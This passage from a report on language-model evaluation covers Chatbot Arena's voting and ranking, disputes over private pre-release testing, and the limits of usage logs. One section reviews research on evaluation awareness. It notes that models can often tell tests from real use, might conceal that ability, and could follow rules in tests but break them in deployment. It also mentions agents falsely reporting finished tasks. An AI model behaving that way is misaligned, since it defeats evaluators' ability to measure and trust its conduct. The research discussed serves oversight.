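### Live voting in Chatbot Arena

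Live voting uses current prompts, so its test items change with what people ask. The best-known example, Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The operators later renamed it LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

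A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. It gives each model i a strength π_i and estimates the probability that it beats model j as

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The method can compare two models that voters never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons through other models connects them.

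*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. This change makes the votes more current than a fixed test, but it also causes a problem for the ranking, because a retired model's old votes still count even though they came from a different mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four.

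Arena's users are not representative of everyone who uses language models. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Prompts also repeat. About 20% of the prompts in 197,217 single-turn conversations with the researchers' own models were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A model developer who has one month's prompts can therefore prepare for some of the next month's.

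To estimate the value of such data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They measured how often it beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

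The model improved on Arena's prompts but not on general knowledge. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much in live voting. This is a fair objection to the exact figures, but the experiment still shows that training on data from the platform can improve a model's results on the platform's prompts without making it better in general.

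### Private tests before release

The more heated dispute concerns which scores developers publish. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models that Meta tested on the platform shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. In a live experiment, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

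In one of their simulations, private testing raised the best score by around 100 points. LMArena replies that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also points out, correctly, that the difference between the two identical copies was within the normal margin of error, since their confidence intervals overlapped. But a company that picks the highest of many scores benefits from that error. With intervals of about ±20 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

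Fresh votes after release gradually remove this bias, as LMArena says, but they don't remove the gain from choosing a version that Arena's voters really prefer. LMArena sees this gain as useful because it helps developers find their best model. For other users, it is an improvement only if they want the same things as Arena's voters. The Llama 4 entry was a version that Meta had customized for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models.

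Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks. The critics argue that only a few large companies made extensive use of private testing, while the operators say that the policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the platform's current rules, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model. A score from such tests remains "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes. The platform also lists retired models publicly, which addresses one of the critics' complaints. But it shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so companies that test more can still collect more data.

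### Models that can tell a test from real use

In October 2026, Arena added measures of unwanted behavior in real sessions, such as taking actions the user did not request or falsely reporting that a task is finished. The company argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Arena has a commercial interest in this argument, but researchers have found that models can often detect tests.

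For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. They showed the records to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

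The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest. The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model works as an agent.

These figures come from asking models directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. A model could also conceal its ability, which would make the true figure higher. In a separate experiment, all six models tested rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings.

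Researchers can examine a model's internal activity to check whether it distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts, without having to ask it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with linear probes, simple classifiers that take this activity as input, and the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models distinguish the two better. A probe can show that the information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it.

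These results are direct evidence of a distribution shift, because a model can separate test inputs from real ones only if the two differ. Many of the clues, such as the polished wording of an exam question, are probably obvious to people too. The difference may not matter much for most capability tests, because a model that recognizes an arithmetic problem as a test still has to solve it. It matters more when the test measures a model's behavior rather than its ability. A model could follow the rules during tests and break them in use, and a larger test of the same kind would not reveal this.

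### What logs of real use leave out

Unlike built tests, logs show how common each kind of request is, so a developer can use them to weight a built test to match actual use or to notice a new kind of request that the test lacks. But logs don't normally record whether an answer was right. Votes and AI judges provide preferences instead, and a voter who asks about an unfamiliar subject may prefer a confident mistake to a careful correct answer. Experts could label a sample of the log, but this costs about as much as building a test.

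Privacy limits what developers can release. The version of WildChat that Seegmiller and Preum used leaves out toxic conversations and messages with personal information. Medical, financial and abusive messages are probably rarer in such a collection than in real use, although mistakes in answering them can be especially harmful. Arena also removes personal data and releases only some of its conversations.

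Live tests also can't be repeated exactly, because the users, prompts and competing models change. Saving the prompts makes the test repeatable but turns it into a static benchmark that developers can train on. Developers often train on real prompts anyway, so a published log may soon be in-distribution for newer models.

The deployed model also influences what people ask. Suppose a chatbot handles 90% of writing requests well but only 40% of spreadsheet requests. If spreadsheets make up 30% of requests at first and writing makes up the rest, it succeeds on 75% overall. Disappointed users then stop asking about spreadsheets, whose share falls to 5%, and the success rate rises to 87.5% although the model hasn't changed. Spreadsheet requests, which it still handles badly, have almost disappeared from the log. If the developer trains the next model on this log, that model will have few spreadsheet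 examples to learn from.

The design of the service can have a similar effect. On Chatbot Arena, the share of Chinese prompts rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the platform introduced a leaderboard for Chinese, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer who used the March prompts to predict later demand would have overestimated the share of Chinese prompts.
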